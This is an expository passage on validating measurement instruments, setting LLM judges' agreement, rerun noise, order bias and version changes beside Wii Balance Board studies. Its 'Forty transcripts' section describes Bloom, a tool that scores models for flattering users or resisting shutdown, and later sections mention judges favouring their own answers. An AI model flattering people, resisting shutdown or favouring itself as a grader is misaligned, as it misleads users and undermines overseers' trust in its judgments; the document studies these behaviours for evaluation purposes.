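Kappa depends on the mix of labels, much as the intraclass correlation for a balance board depends on how much balance varies between people. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and had two physicians judge the same 911 items. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items, with a kappa of 0.51. In the original HealthBench, pairs of physicians agreed slightly more often, about 78% of the time. But because 77% of their labels were "met", chance would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.38. The Japanese physicians' labels were closer to an even split, which left more room for agreement beyond chance, so their higher kappa does not necessarily mean that they judged more consistently.

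Test programs can look better than they are for the same reason. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to write programs that check AI solutions to scientific data problems. PhD students spent 175 hours writing and validating reference checks for 50 of the problems. The two sets of checks agreed on 87.5% of 424 solutions. A simpler method of generating checks rejected every correct solution but still agreed with the students' checks 86.1% of the time, because most solutions were wrong.

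Kappa separates the two methods clearly. It is 0 for the simpler one, and the published percentages imply about 0.52 for the better one. They also allow a reconstruction of its verdicts:

| | Students' checks accept | Students' checks reject |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-written checks accept | 39 | 33 |
| LLM-written checks reject | 20 | 332 |

Moussa and colleagues used accepted solutions to train other models, so the important figure is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which is 39 out of 72, or 54%. Neither the agreement nor kappa shows this. They describe accepted solutions as reliably matching what the students' checks would accept, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The training still improved the models' scores on a separate benchmark, so the checks were good enough to be useful.

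OpenAI did not report kappa for GDPval's grader, on the grounds that its scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 are ordered. Weighted kappa is designed for ordered scores and treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a complete reversal. Huang and colleagues used it for one of their judges. Reporting it for GDPval would have shown how much of the 65.7% agreement came from the human's work usually winning.

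### Forty transcripts for twelve behaviours

Some judges score dangerous or undesirable behaviour instead of the quality of work. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic that tests how often a model does things like flatter users or resist being shut down. One AI model invents situations that might provoke the behaviour and plays the user. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The tool's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

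The developers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the transcripts, was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The developers had already revised the judge's instructions after studying these two models' mistakes, which they acknowledge probably helped both models in the comparison. They labelled the 40 transcripts only after finalising the instructions, which is better than reusing the transcripts that had guided the revisions. But they don't report how well two people agree on these scores, so we can't compare the 0.86 with agreement between humans.

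The sample is also small, at 40 transcripts, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The transcripts cover 12 behaviours, an average of about three each, so a judge could recognise one of them poorly without much effect on the overall correlation.

Rank correlation can also be high when two graders disagree about which transcripts reach a cut-off. Suppose a person gives four transcripts scores of 4, 6, 8 and 9, and the judge gives them 2, 4, 6 and 7. The order is identical, so Spearman's correlation is 1. But if a score of 7 or more means the behaviour is present, the person finds it in two transcripts and the judge in only one. Because of this problem, Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most consistently at the two ends of the scale, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic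 pattern.

The researchers also ran a test that needed no human labels. They instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours, hid those instructions from the judge, and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and its normal version. The tool gave clearly higher scores to the altered model for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the normal model promoted itself about as often. The test is like checking a force plate with an object of unknown weight. It shows that the tool can detect a strong behaviour, but not whether a reported rate of 30% should be 20%.

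### Comparing the judge with a left-out annotator

A developer who wants to replace people needs to know whether the judge would be as good a member of the panel as one of them. Calderon and colleagues (2025) designed the alternative annotator test to answer this. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or the left-out person is closer to the labels of the remaining people.
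3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the left-out person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The developer sets the allowance in advance, to reflect how much cheaper the judge is.
5. Repeat this for each person. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

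Suppose three lawyers and an automated judge grade 100 memoranda. The judge is closer than the first lawyer to the other two lawyers' grades on 15 memoranda, the first lawyer is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties, the judge does at least as well on 80% and the lawyer on 85%. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge has to beat 75%, and it seems to do so. But the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 6 points, so the result could easily be chance. With the same proportions in 1,000 memoranda, the standard error would be about 2 points and the judge would succeed against this lawyer.

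The test avoids the problem that majority votes cause, because it compares the judge and the left-out person with the same reference. The developer must also state how much accuracy they would give up for a lower price. GDPval's grader fell about 5 points short of an expert, so it would have little chance of passing if the developer allowed no loss of accuracy, but it might pass if they allowed a loss of 10 points.

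The test cannot correct for a poor panel. If two of the three lawyers believe that a repealed statute is still in force, an automated judge that makes the same mistake will score higher than the lawyer who knows the statute was repealed. Careless labeling by the panel also makes the test easier for the judge to pass, because the left-out person then matches the others less often.

### Who labels the sample, and how large it is

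Many validation samples contain somewhere between 20 and 1,000 items, although the medical benchmarks have far more:

| Source | Items | Who provided the reference | Result for the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 transcripts | The tool's developers | Spearman's correlation 0.86 |
| Zhang and Coston | 105 responses | One of the researchers | Kappa 0 to 0.95, depending on the question |
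| Huang and colleagues | 135 per judge | Majority of five experts | Kappa 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Moussa and colleagues | 424 solutions | PhD students, through their checks | 87.5% agreement |
| HealthBench | 29,511 | 186 physicians | Macro F1 0.709 |
| *ClinConsensus* | 82,500 | Two groups of physicians | Macro F1 0.779 and 0.738 |

The last column can't be used to rank the graders, because the measures, tasks and mix of labels differ. The two medical judges were tested on the largest samples and against the most independent reference, so their modest scores are better established than the high scores from small samples.

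If a judge agrees with an expert on 80% of items, the margin of error on that figure is about 12 percentage points with a sample of 40 items, 7 with 135 and 2.5 with 1,000. A sample of 40 is therefore too small to show whether a judge is 5 points worse than a person, the gap OpenAI found for GDPval.

These margins assume that the items are independent, and often they are not. Hisada and colleagues collected 997 reference judgments to check their grader, but these cover only 77 replies, with about 13 criteria for each. A judge that misunderstands a reply may get several of the criteria for it wrong. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same reply would make the 997 judgments about as informative as 450 independent ones. The 424 solutions that Moussa and colleagues used come from only 50 problems, so they may not be independent either. Labelling a few criteria for each of many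 replies usually gives a more precise result than labelling every criterion for a few replies.

When developers label the sample themselves, the judge's agreement with them shows that it applies their instructions as they intended. That is useful evidence, but experts from outside the project might reject the instructions or apply them differently. Zhang and Coston checked whether a program used an accepted statistical method, and one trained person could probably label most such cases correctly. Whether an AI system has flattered someone is more a matter of opinion, so a single developer's label is a weaker reference, and at least two people should label each transcript independently.

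## Repeating the measurement, and changing the instrument

A board that agrees with a force plate on average can still be too inconsistent to track one patient. Suppose it reads 5 cm too high on half of all tests and 5 cm too low on the rest. The average over 100 patients will be about right, but a therapist who tests one patient before and after treatment may see a change of 10 cm when the patient's balance hasn't changed. An LLM judge can likewise give the same answer different scores on repeated runs, and its developer can replace it with a new version that grades differently.

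### How large a change has to be

Whatever share of the variation in scores the ICC doesn't attribute to real differences between people, 1 − ICC, is error. This gives the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical error of a single score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − ICC)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores across people. A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, so its typical error is √2 times as large. About 95% of the changes that error alone produces are smaller than 1.96 times this figure, which is the minimum detectable change:

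MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The highest and lowest test-retest ICCs in the 2010 study by Clark's team were 0.94 and 0.66. If path lengths have an SD of 10 cm, an ICC of 0.94 gives an SEM of 2.4 cm and an MDC of 6.8 cm, while an ICC of 0.66 gives an SEM of 5.8 cm and an MDC of 16.2 cm. If a patient's path shortens by 10 cm, the therapist can be fairly confident of a real change with the higher ICC but not with the lower one.

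A researcher who only wants the average change in a group can use a much less precise test. With 25 patients and independent errors, the MDC for the average is one-fifth of the MDC for a single patient, so even the noisier test can detect an average change of 3.2 cm.

The SEM also depends less on the group tested than the ICC does. In a group whose scores have an SD of only 5 cm, the ICC of the same test with an SEM of 2.4 cm drops from 0.94 to 0.76, but the SEM and the MDC stay the same.

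A better instrument may help little, because much of the error can be the patient's own variation from test to test, as in the study by Vredeveld's team. Averaging several trials per visit helps more. If their errors are independent, three trials reduce an MDC of 16.2 cm to 9.4 cm.

### Swapping one board for another

The MDC is valid only if the therapist uses the same instrument both times, so that any constant bias cancels when the scores are subtracted. This is why therapists are advised to compare results only within one board. Suppose one board reads 5% too high and another 2% too high. A patient whose true path is 20 cm both times scores 21.0 cm on the first board and 20.4 cm on the second, and so appears to improve by 0.6 cm.

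In one patient, a 0.6 cm difference between boards is usually too small to distinguish from noise, but it matters more in a study of 100 patients. If the MDC is 4 cm for one patient, it is only 0.4 cm for the average of 100, while the difference between the boards stays the same. A clinic that replaced its board halfway through such a study could mistake that difference for a benefit of the treatment.

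*Interchangeability of the Wii Balance Board for Bipedal Balance Assessment* (Bonnechère, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) tested how much boards differ. Six healthy adults stood on each of four boards for three 30-second trials, with the board on top of a force plate. For each of the 72 trials, the researchers calculated nine measures of sway from both devices and subtracted one device's result from the other's. They then calculated how well these differences agreed across the four boards.

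The ICC was between 0.70 and 0.99 for seven measures, including path length, but only 0.33 and 0.35 for two measures of side-to-side sway. None of the nine measures differed significantly between boards. Bonnechère and colleagues concluded that clinics can use different boards interchangeably and pool their results, but advised caution with side-to-side measures.

Six people are too few to support this conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the path length ICC runs from −0.11 to 0.96, and a test on so few people would detect only large differences between boards. Some of the published confidence limits are also too low to be possible for a single board, so the ICCs seem to describe the average of all four boards. The path length ICC of 0.70 would then be about 0.37 for a single board.

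It is also unclear what a low ICC means here, since the researchers applied it to the boards' errors and not to the sway itself. If all four boards read exactly 1 cm too high for everybody, they would be interchangeable, but there would be no differences in error between people for the ICC to detect. Both the low ICCs for side-to-side sway and the high ICCs are therefore weak evidence about whether the boards are interchangeable. Keeping each patient on one board avoids the question at no extra cost. In a trial with several clinics, researchers can also assign treated and untreated patients to the same boards, so that each board's bias affects both groups equally.

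### Running the same judge twice

Developers usually try to make an LLM judge repeatable by fixing its version and setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so the same prompt should produce the same verdict every time.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four AI judges from Google and Anthropic each grade the same stored answers from ten AI models ten times. In two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each answer with one from an older model. The chance that two runs by the same judge gave different verdicts on the same comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

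With the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two runs on the same Arena-Hard comparison disagreed 4.9% of the time on average. The verdict changed at least once in 12.5% of comparisons, and in those, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A single verdict on a close comparison therefore depends heavily on chance.

Ayyagari suspects the servers are responsible. They process many users' requests together, which can change the order in which they add numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. The experiment did not test this. The platform may also have returned some stored replies instead of grading again, in which case the true rates are higher. Newer models have since succeeded all four judges and could have different rates.

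A judge's scores vary more at higher temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, a 2026 paper on flattery by AI models, a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The judge's average scores ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures, but the responses came from three widely separated levels of flattery, which makes ranking easy.

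In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on the 1,000-point scale of the national school-leaving exam. The variance between repeated scores by the same judge was 1,877, so the SEM was √1,877 = 43 points and the MDC was 120 points. If a student revises an essay and the judge's score rises by 80 points, noise in the judge's scoring could account for all of it.

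Part of that noise comes from the temperature of 0.7, which Sunkavalli chose because it is typical in practice. Averaging three scores would lower the MDC to 69 points, but it would not correct for a judge that is too strict, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the essays an average of 189 points lower than people did.

### The order of the answers and the wording of the prompt

A judge can give the same verdict every time because it keeps choosing the answer in the same position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave judges each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position preference should choose each position about half the time. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, but it chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose one position about 63% of the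 time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no preference.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that reversing the order changed 32% of individual verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and 12% to 15% for four versions of the larger MiniMax M2. Reversing the order changed far more verdicts than rerunning did in Ayyagari's tests, although the judges and tasks were different.

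Order effects also depend on how difficult the questions are. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, a median of 9% of verdicts changed with the order on MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot questions, and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. A developer who checks for order effects only on easy pairs will underestimate them. Ayyagari found the same overall winner in both orders, but one of the two models compared was clearly stronger.

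Swapping the order cancels a judge's average preference for one position, but the effect of the prompt's wording is harder to deal with because the same instructions can be phrased in countless ways. Sunkavalli reworded the scoring guide without changing its meaning and checked whether the judges' ranking from most lenient to strictest changed. About 5% of pairs of judges changed places in Portuguese and about 22% in English, so which of two judges looks more lenient can depend on how the English prompt is worded.

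*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking a judge's consistency across prompts before comparing it with people. It also uses a reliability measure much like the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), with 0.7 as the minimum. A reliability of 0.7 may be enough for comparing large groups of answers, but for single answers, if the standard deviation is 10 points, the minimal detectable change (MDC) is 15 points.

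### Using a different judge

The effect of changing the judge depends on the question. It is usually easy to tell from a reply whether a model has refused. For *SciIntBench*, a test of whether AI models refuse to help with research misconduct, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 label 20,548 responses, and the two judges agreed on 96.3% of them (kappa = 0.94).

Judges agree less about which of two replies is better. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) tested a system that writes supportive replies to people in distress on social media. It beat a simpler method using the same language model in 75%, 56% or 73% of comparisons, depending on the judge. With another language model, the same three judges gave it 62%, 83% and 86%. The first judge was the most favourable with the first model and the least favourable with the second, so no fixed correction for that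 judge would fit both. All three judges preferred the new system in most comparisons with both models, which makes the direction of the result more credible than its size.

Rankings can change as well. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one could be expected to beat the other, for example because its maker sells it as the stronger product. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of these expectations held in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run with every judge. Gemini was the only judge to rank itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. It may favour its own answers, or the judges may have treated answers cut off at the length limit differently.

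In Sunkavalli's essay scores, changing the judge can be compared directly with changing the board. The strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 had similar correlations with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). If a student's first draft and revision go to two judges picked at random from this panel, the error also includes differences in strictness and in which qualities each judge scores highly. The MDC then rises from 120 to about 270 points, more than a quarter of the scale.

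### Judges that change or disappear

A balance board changes only through wear, which had no significant effect in the tests by Bartlett's team. It also keeps working if Nintendo stops selling the product. But many LLM judges run on a company's servers, and the company can update or withdraw them.

Model withdrawals disrupted two of the 2026 studies. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it scored the English ones.

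Sunkavalli also measured how replacing a judge with a newer model changed the average score of the same Portuguese essays:

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

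If a school switched its grading from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, scores would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. The previous model change had raised scores, so the school could not have predicted the fall from experience. In Ayyagari's tests, the same change of judge lowered the average score on MT-Bench, an AI benchmark with a scale of 1 to 10, from 8.33 to 7.64 for identical answers.

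A new judge can also cause worse problems than a shift in the average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three judges on proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of specially chosen proposals, but the difference was small and uncertain on ordinary ones.

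Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so someone reading a few of its replies might notice nothing wrong. Its scores removed 59% of the proposals that the previous version had placed in the top 30%. Picking 30% at random would have replaced 70%, so the new scores were little better than chance for selecting the top proposals. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores. The same version could still distinguish good work from bad on reviews of computer code.

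The easiest protection is to keep a fixed set of work and have both versions of the judge score it. Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays would usually be enough to detect four of the five changes in the table, but that the 19-point change would need about 100. If the difference between the two versions' scores varies from essay to essay with an SD of 47 points, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, which is too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points. The developer has to collect the old judge's scores while that judge is still available.

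*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual leaderboard, follows the same rule as a clinic that keeps each patient on one board. Each version of the leaderboard uses a single panel of judges for all its results, and only scores within a version are comparable. Older models keep the scores that earlier panels gave them. If the organisers also store the models' answers, a new panel can grade them again even after the models are no longer available. A clinic can't use a new board to re-measure a patient's balance as it was last year.

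Developers can also choose a judge whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are free to download. Zhang and Yang did so, which let them fix the exact version of each judge. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, so having one is the closest equivalent to owning a balance board.

### The smallest gap on a leaderboard

The counterpart of the MDC for a leaderboard is the smallest gap between two models that exceeds the grader's noise. It can be estimated from how often verdicts change between runs. If a judge prefers an answer with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, the average disagreement of 4.9% implies a variance of about 0.025. The benchmark has 500 prompts, so the noise in a model's win rate is:

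√(0.025 / 500) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

smallest gap = 1.96 × √2 × 0.7 = 1.9 percentage points

If one model wins 61% of its comparisons and another wins 60%, running the same judge again could easily reverse their order. For the judge Claude Haiku 4.5, whose verdicts hardly ever changed between runs, the smallest gap that can be distinguished from run-to-run variation is only 0.3 points.

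This covers only a repeat with the same 500 prompts. Most readers want to know which model is better in general, and another 500 prompts would give different win rates even with a perfectly repeatable judge. Allowing for this variation, if two models each win about half their comparisons, the smallest detectable gap between them is about 6 points, or about 4 if they tend to do well on the same prompts.

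Ayyagari's results show the same pattern. A ranking of ten models has nine pairs of neighbours. With Gemini as the judge, the data could not establish which model was better in six of the nine pairs on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval 2. Removing the judge's noise from the calculation left both counts unchanged. Rerunning a judge is therefore a poor substitute for adding prompts, although it is the only way to measure the judge's noise. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and results from more than one judge.

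*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reached a similar conclusion after running its judge ten times on 200 items per task. The uncertainty from reruns was about as large as the typical gap between the scores of neighbouring models, so its developers advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

The threshold accounts only for random error, so a gap above it can still come from a judge's bias towards one model's style. Changing the judge can expose this bias if the new judge doesn't share it.

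## Carrying a validation over to other people, tasks and models

The first validation study of the balance board tested 30 healthy people with an average age of about 24, but clinicians want to use the board on stroke survivors, older people and children. AI developers do something similar when they check an LLM judge on one set of models and then use it to grade newer models or work in another language. In both cases, the original result holds only if nothing about the new people, models or language changes the measure's error.

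### Three meanings of "valid"

Researchers who call the board valid for a group of patients may mean that it agrees with a force plate in that group, that patients get similar scores when they repeat the test, or that patients score differently from healthy people. These are separate claims. Adding exactly 50% to every path length would make the board disagree badly with the plate, but its scores would be just as repeatable and would separate patients from healthy people just as well.

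Something close to this happened in a study of multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease that damages the brain and spinal cord. Severini, Straudi and colleagues (2017), in *Use of Nintendo Wii Balance Board for posturographic analysis of Multiple Sclerosis*, compared 18 patients with 18 healthy people of similar age. The patients had only slight balance problems, scoring 53 out of 56 on average on the Berg Balance Scale, a set of 14 tasks that a clinician scores. Everyone stood on the board and on a plate in separate trials. These are the averages with eyes open:

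| | Plate | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Path length, healthy people | 203 mm | 332 mm |
| Path length, MS patients | 303 mm | 478 mm |
| Sway speed, healthy people | 10.2 mm/s | 11.1 mm/s |
| Sway speed, MS patients | 15.2 mm/s | 16.3 mm/s |

Healthy people had a longer average path on the board than patients had on the plate, so a cut-off set from plate data would class the average healthy person on the board as a patient. Yet the board separated the two groups almost as well as the plate did. The researchers trained one program on each device's measures to tell patients from healthy people. When people kept their eyes open, the plate's program was right 83.3% of the time and the board's 80.6%, a difference of about one person in 36. When they closed their eyes, both programs were right about 85% of the time.

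The 50% excess in path length is probably a mistake in the analysis. Speed is path length divided by time, so the healthy group's figures imply a recording of 20 seconds on the plate (202.5/10.2) and 30 seconds on the board (332.1/11.1). The patients' figures and the eyes-closed tests give the same two durations. Severini and colleagues state that they used 30 seconds of every trial, but the plate's path lengths seem to cover only 20. The speeds, which don't have this problem, are 7 to 20% higher on the board, close to the 8 to 15% excess in path length that Vredeveld's team found when people stood on two legs.

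The slip ruined the agreement in path length but had little effect on the sorting, because each program learned from one device's scores and rescaled them first. A program trained on the plate's path lengths would have done badly with the board's. The study also provides no evidence on repeatability, because the ICCs it reports as reliability compare the two devices rather than two visits.

### Children, older adults and patients

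In *Field assessment of balance in 10 to 14 year old children*, Larsen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2014) tested agreement and repeatability in 54 Danish children. They set up a board and a plate in a school sports hall, with football and playground noise outside. Each child did four standing tests three times on one device, rested for 10 to 12 minutes and repeated them on the other. The score for each test was the median of the three path lengths. The children did the tests again two hours later.

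The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which, like the absolute-agreement ICC, falls when one device reads higher than the other. The coefficient was 0.74 to 0.87 between the board and the plate. Between the two sessions, it was 0.76 to 0.83 for the board and 0.79 to 0.86 for the plate. The two devices therefore agreed with each other about as well as each agreed with itself two hours later, which suggests that most of the disagreement came from the children rather than the devices.

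However, the bias changed direction between tests. When the children stood on two legs with their eyes open, the board's average path was 6 cm (11%) longer than the plate's, but it was 5 cm (4%) shorter on the dominant leg and 10 cm (7%) shorter on the other. Chance is an unlikely explanation with 53 children, and so is practice, because the researchers randomised the order of the devices. Larsen and colleagues consider the bias a minor issue. Its cause may lie outside the board, since one clinician ran all the plate tests and two ran the board tests, and the children faced a different wall on each device. Whatever the cause, using the two-leg result to correct the one-leg scores would make them worse.

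*Validity and reliability of the Nintendo Wii Balance Board to assess standing balance* (Scaglioni-Solano and Aragón-Vargas, 2014) tested the board with older adults by placing it on top of the plate. The 37 volunteers, whose average age was 69, did five tests, some of them on a foam cushion. The board's scores accounted for 78 to 97% of the variation in the plate's, and on the first day they averaged 2 to 7% higher than the plate's.

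Twenty of the volunteers came back for a second day. Both devices recorded the same eyes-closed trials, but the average path was 3.2 cm longer than on the first day when measured by the plate and only 0.2 cm longer when measured by the board. A constant bias would have cancelled out of this comparison, so the board's bias must have changed between the two days. Scaglioni-Solano and Aragón-Vargas report that the difference was no longer significant once they averaged each person's three trials, but averaging reduces the number of data points without changing the size of the gap. The gap is about 6% of the path, which is too small to matter for one patient but large enough to distort the results of a group study. The volunteers attended exercise classes every week, so the results provide little evidence about frail people.

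*Validity of the Nintendo Wii® balance board* (Holmes, Jenkins and colleagues, 2013) tested 20 people with Parkinson's disease on a board and a plate. The ICCs between the devices were 0.92 to 0.98, higher than the 0.77 to 0.89 in the first study of healthy adults. An ICC rises when the people in a group differ more from each other, as patients often do, so the higher ICCs don't mean that the board measures people with Parkinson's more accurately. In the MS study, the ICC between the devices for sway speed with eyes open was 0.54 for the healthy group and 0.84 for the patients, whose speeds were more than twice as spread out.

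*Instrumented Static and Dynamic Balance Assessment after Stroke Using Wii Balance Boards* (Bower, McGinley and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 stroke survivors twice, a week apart. The ICCs between the two visits ranged from 0.82 to 0.98 across all the measures taken with the board. The table compares results from the simplest test, standing on two legs with eyes open, with results from the same test in children and older adults.

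| | Children | Older adults | Stroke survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Path length | Path length | Sway speed |
| Standard deviation between people (% of average) | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| Agreement between sessions | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Minimum detectable change, MDC (% of average) | 28% | 25% | 41% |

The stroke survivors have the largest MDC even though their scores agree best between sessions. The board can rank them well despite a large error in each score because they differ so much from each other. But if a patient sways at 1.3 cm per second, the speed has to fall below 0.8 before a therapist can be confident of a real improvement. The true MDC may be larger, because Bower and colleagues used an ICC for the average of several measurements. If that average covers both visits, the ICC for a single visit would be about 0.77 and the MDC about 54%.

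They did not use a force plate, so the study does not show whether the board agrees with one. Instead they compared the board's measures with four clinical tests, such as walking ten metres or leaning forward as far as possible. People who swayed faster did worse on all four, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 in size. How evenly people spread their weight between their legs did not correlate significantly with any of the tests. Results like these are hard to interpret because walking also depends on things like leg strength, and a weak correlation may only mean that the two tests measure different abilities.

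*Validity and Reliability of the Posturographic Outcomes of a Portable Balance Board* (Meier, Calisti and colleagues, 2025) divided the work in a similar way for the Tymo, a balance board made for rehabilitation. Thirty healthy people, half of them over 60, stood on the Tymo while it rested on a force plate. The researchers could not test patients on the plate, so they compared stroke patients' Tymo scores with their scores on the Berg scale. The Tymo generally gave lower scores than the plate, whereas the Wii board mostly gives higher ones when people stand on two legs, so a correction for one product would not suit the other.

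In their 2018 review of 25 studies, Clark and colleagues found 12 that had tested repeatability. The coefficients ranged from 0.27 to 0.99, so no single figure can describe the board's reliability. Ross Clark, who led the review and the first validation study, also co-wrote the Parkinson's and stroke studies. Other teams ran the studies of children, older adults and people with MS.

### Light people who stand still

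For the board, it is often reasonable to combine agreement in healthy people with repeatability in patients, because a strain gauge responds to force regardless of diagnosis. The main concern is any difference between the groups that affects the sensors, most obviously body weight.

Suppose each of the four sensors has an independent random error of 0.1 newtons (N). The errors combine to 0.2 N in the difference between the right and left sides. The formula for the centre of pressure multiplies this difference by half the distance between the sensors, 216.5 mm, and divides by the total force:

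800 N person: 216.5 × 0.2/800 = 0.05 mm

400 N person: 216.5 × 0.2/400 = 0.11 mm

Halving the weight therefore doubles the noise in the position. How much this lengthens the path depends on how far the person really moves between readings. If noise and movement are independent, their squares add up, so a real step of 0.2 mm with 0.1 mm of noise becomes √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.224 mm, which is 12% too long. The same sum for four kinds of people gives:

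| | Light person (noise of 0.1 mm per step) | Heavy person (noise of 0.05 mm per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady (real steps of 0.2 mm) | 12% too long | 3% too long |
| Unsteady (real steps of 0.4 mm) | 3% too long | 1% too long |

This is why Huurnink and colleagues estimated that sway velocity could be up to 15% too high for a light, steady person on two legs. The children in the Danish study weighed only 44 kg on average, so Larsen and colleagues had expected less accurate results. The 11% excess on two legs fits this explanation, though separate trials cannot confirm it. The shorter paths on one leg don't fit, because noise in the board can only lengthen a path.

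### Taking a step

Sideways forces hardly matter when people stand still. Scaglioni-Solano and Aragón-Vargas put them at 7 N or less, at most 1.25% of the vertical force. They are larger when someone starts to walk, and the board cannot measure them.

*Can the Nintendo WII Balance Board be Used for a Reliable Assessment* (Verdini, Tigrini and colleagues, 2022) tested the board during the shift from standing on two legs to standing on one. Clinicians are interested in this movement because poor control during it is linked to falls. Ten healthy people with an average age of 22 stood on a board placed on a force plate and stepped forward onto a wooden platform, ten times each. The positions measured by the two devices typically differed by 8 mm from front to back and 12 mm from side to side. In the single-leg study by Huurnink's team, the typical difference was 0.3 mm with eyes open.

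The centre of pressure also travels much further during a step, so the errors are proportionally smaller. The average error was 4 to 16% for distances, depending on the phase and direction of the movement, and 10 to 13% for durations. The ICCs for absolute agreement were still at least 0.95 for all but one of the distances.

Timing errors may contribute as well as sideways forces. In one phase, the published errors imply that the centre of pressure travels about 10 cm in roughly 0.15 seconds. At that speed, a timing error of 10 milliseconds shifts the calculated point by about 7 mm. The board's readings arrived unevenly, about 11 milliseconds apart.

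Verdini and colleagues conclude that the board is usable for this test, and argue that each new kind of movement needs its own validation. Other researchers have validated it for squats, standing up from a chair and reaching. The study did not measure how much people at risk of falling differ from others, so it can't establish whether an error of 16% is acceptable. Its volunteers were young and healthy, so it extends the evidence to a new task but not to patients.

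For the board, a researcher can list most of what could change the error: body weight, the amount and speed of movement, and the sideways force. If a group of patients falls within the range already tested, the earlier result probably holds for them. The stroke survivors weighed 73 kg on average and swayed at average speeds of 1.3 to 2.1 cm per second. The groups in the MS study, who used both the board and a force plate, weighed 65 to 69 kg and swayed at 1.0 to 2.3 cm per second on the plate. This similarity makes the lack of a force plate in the stroke study much less of a problem.

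### Judges that grade their own answers

For an automated grader, the models whose work it scores, and the languages and subjects of that work, correspond to the group of people measured on a balance board. An LLM judge responds to content and wording, so there is no short list of physical quantities to check.

One known problem is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. In OpenAI's GDPval study, the grader agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a paper on judges' preference for related models, points out that simple comparisons can mix bias with quality, and describes earlier work that used questions with checkable answers to separate the two.

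Even then, a judge can seem to favour its own answers when it doesn't. A model that could not solve a difficult maths problem may also be unable to recognise the correct solution, whoever wrote it. Suppose the model compares its own wrong answers with another model's correct ones, and picks its own in 40% of cases. If it also picks a wrong answer by a different model of similar ability over a correct one in 38% of cases, only the remaining 2 percentage points can count as self-preference.

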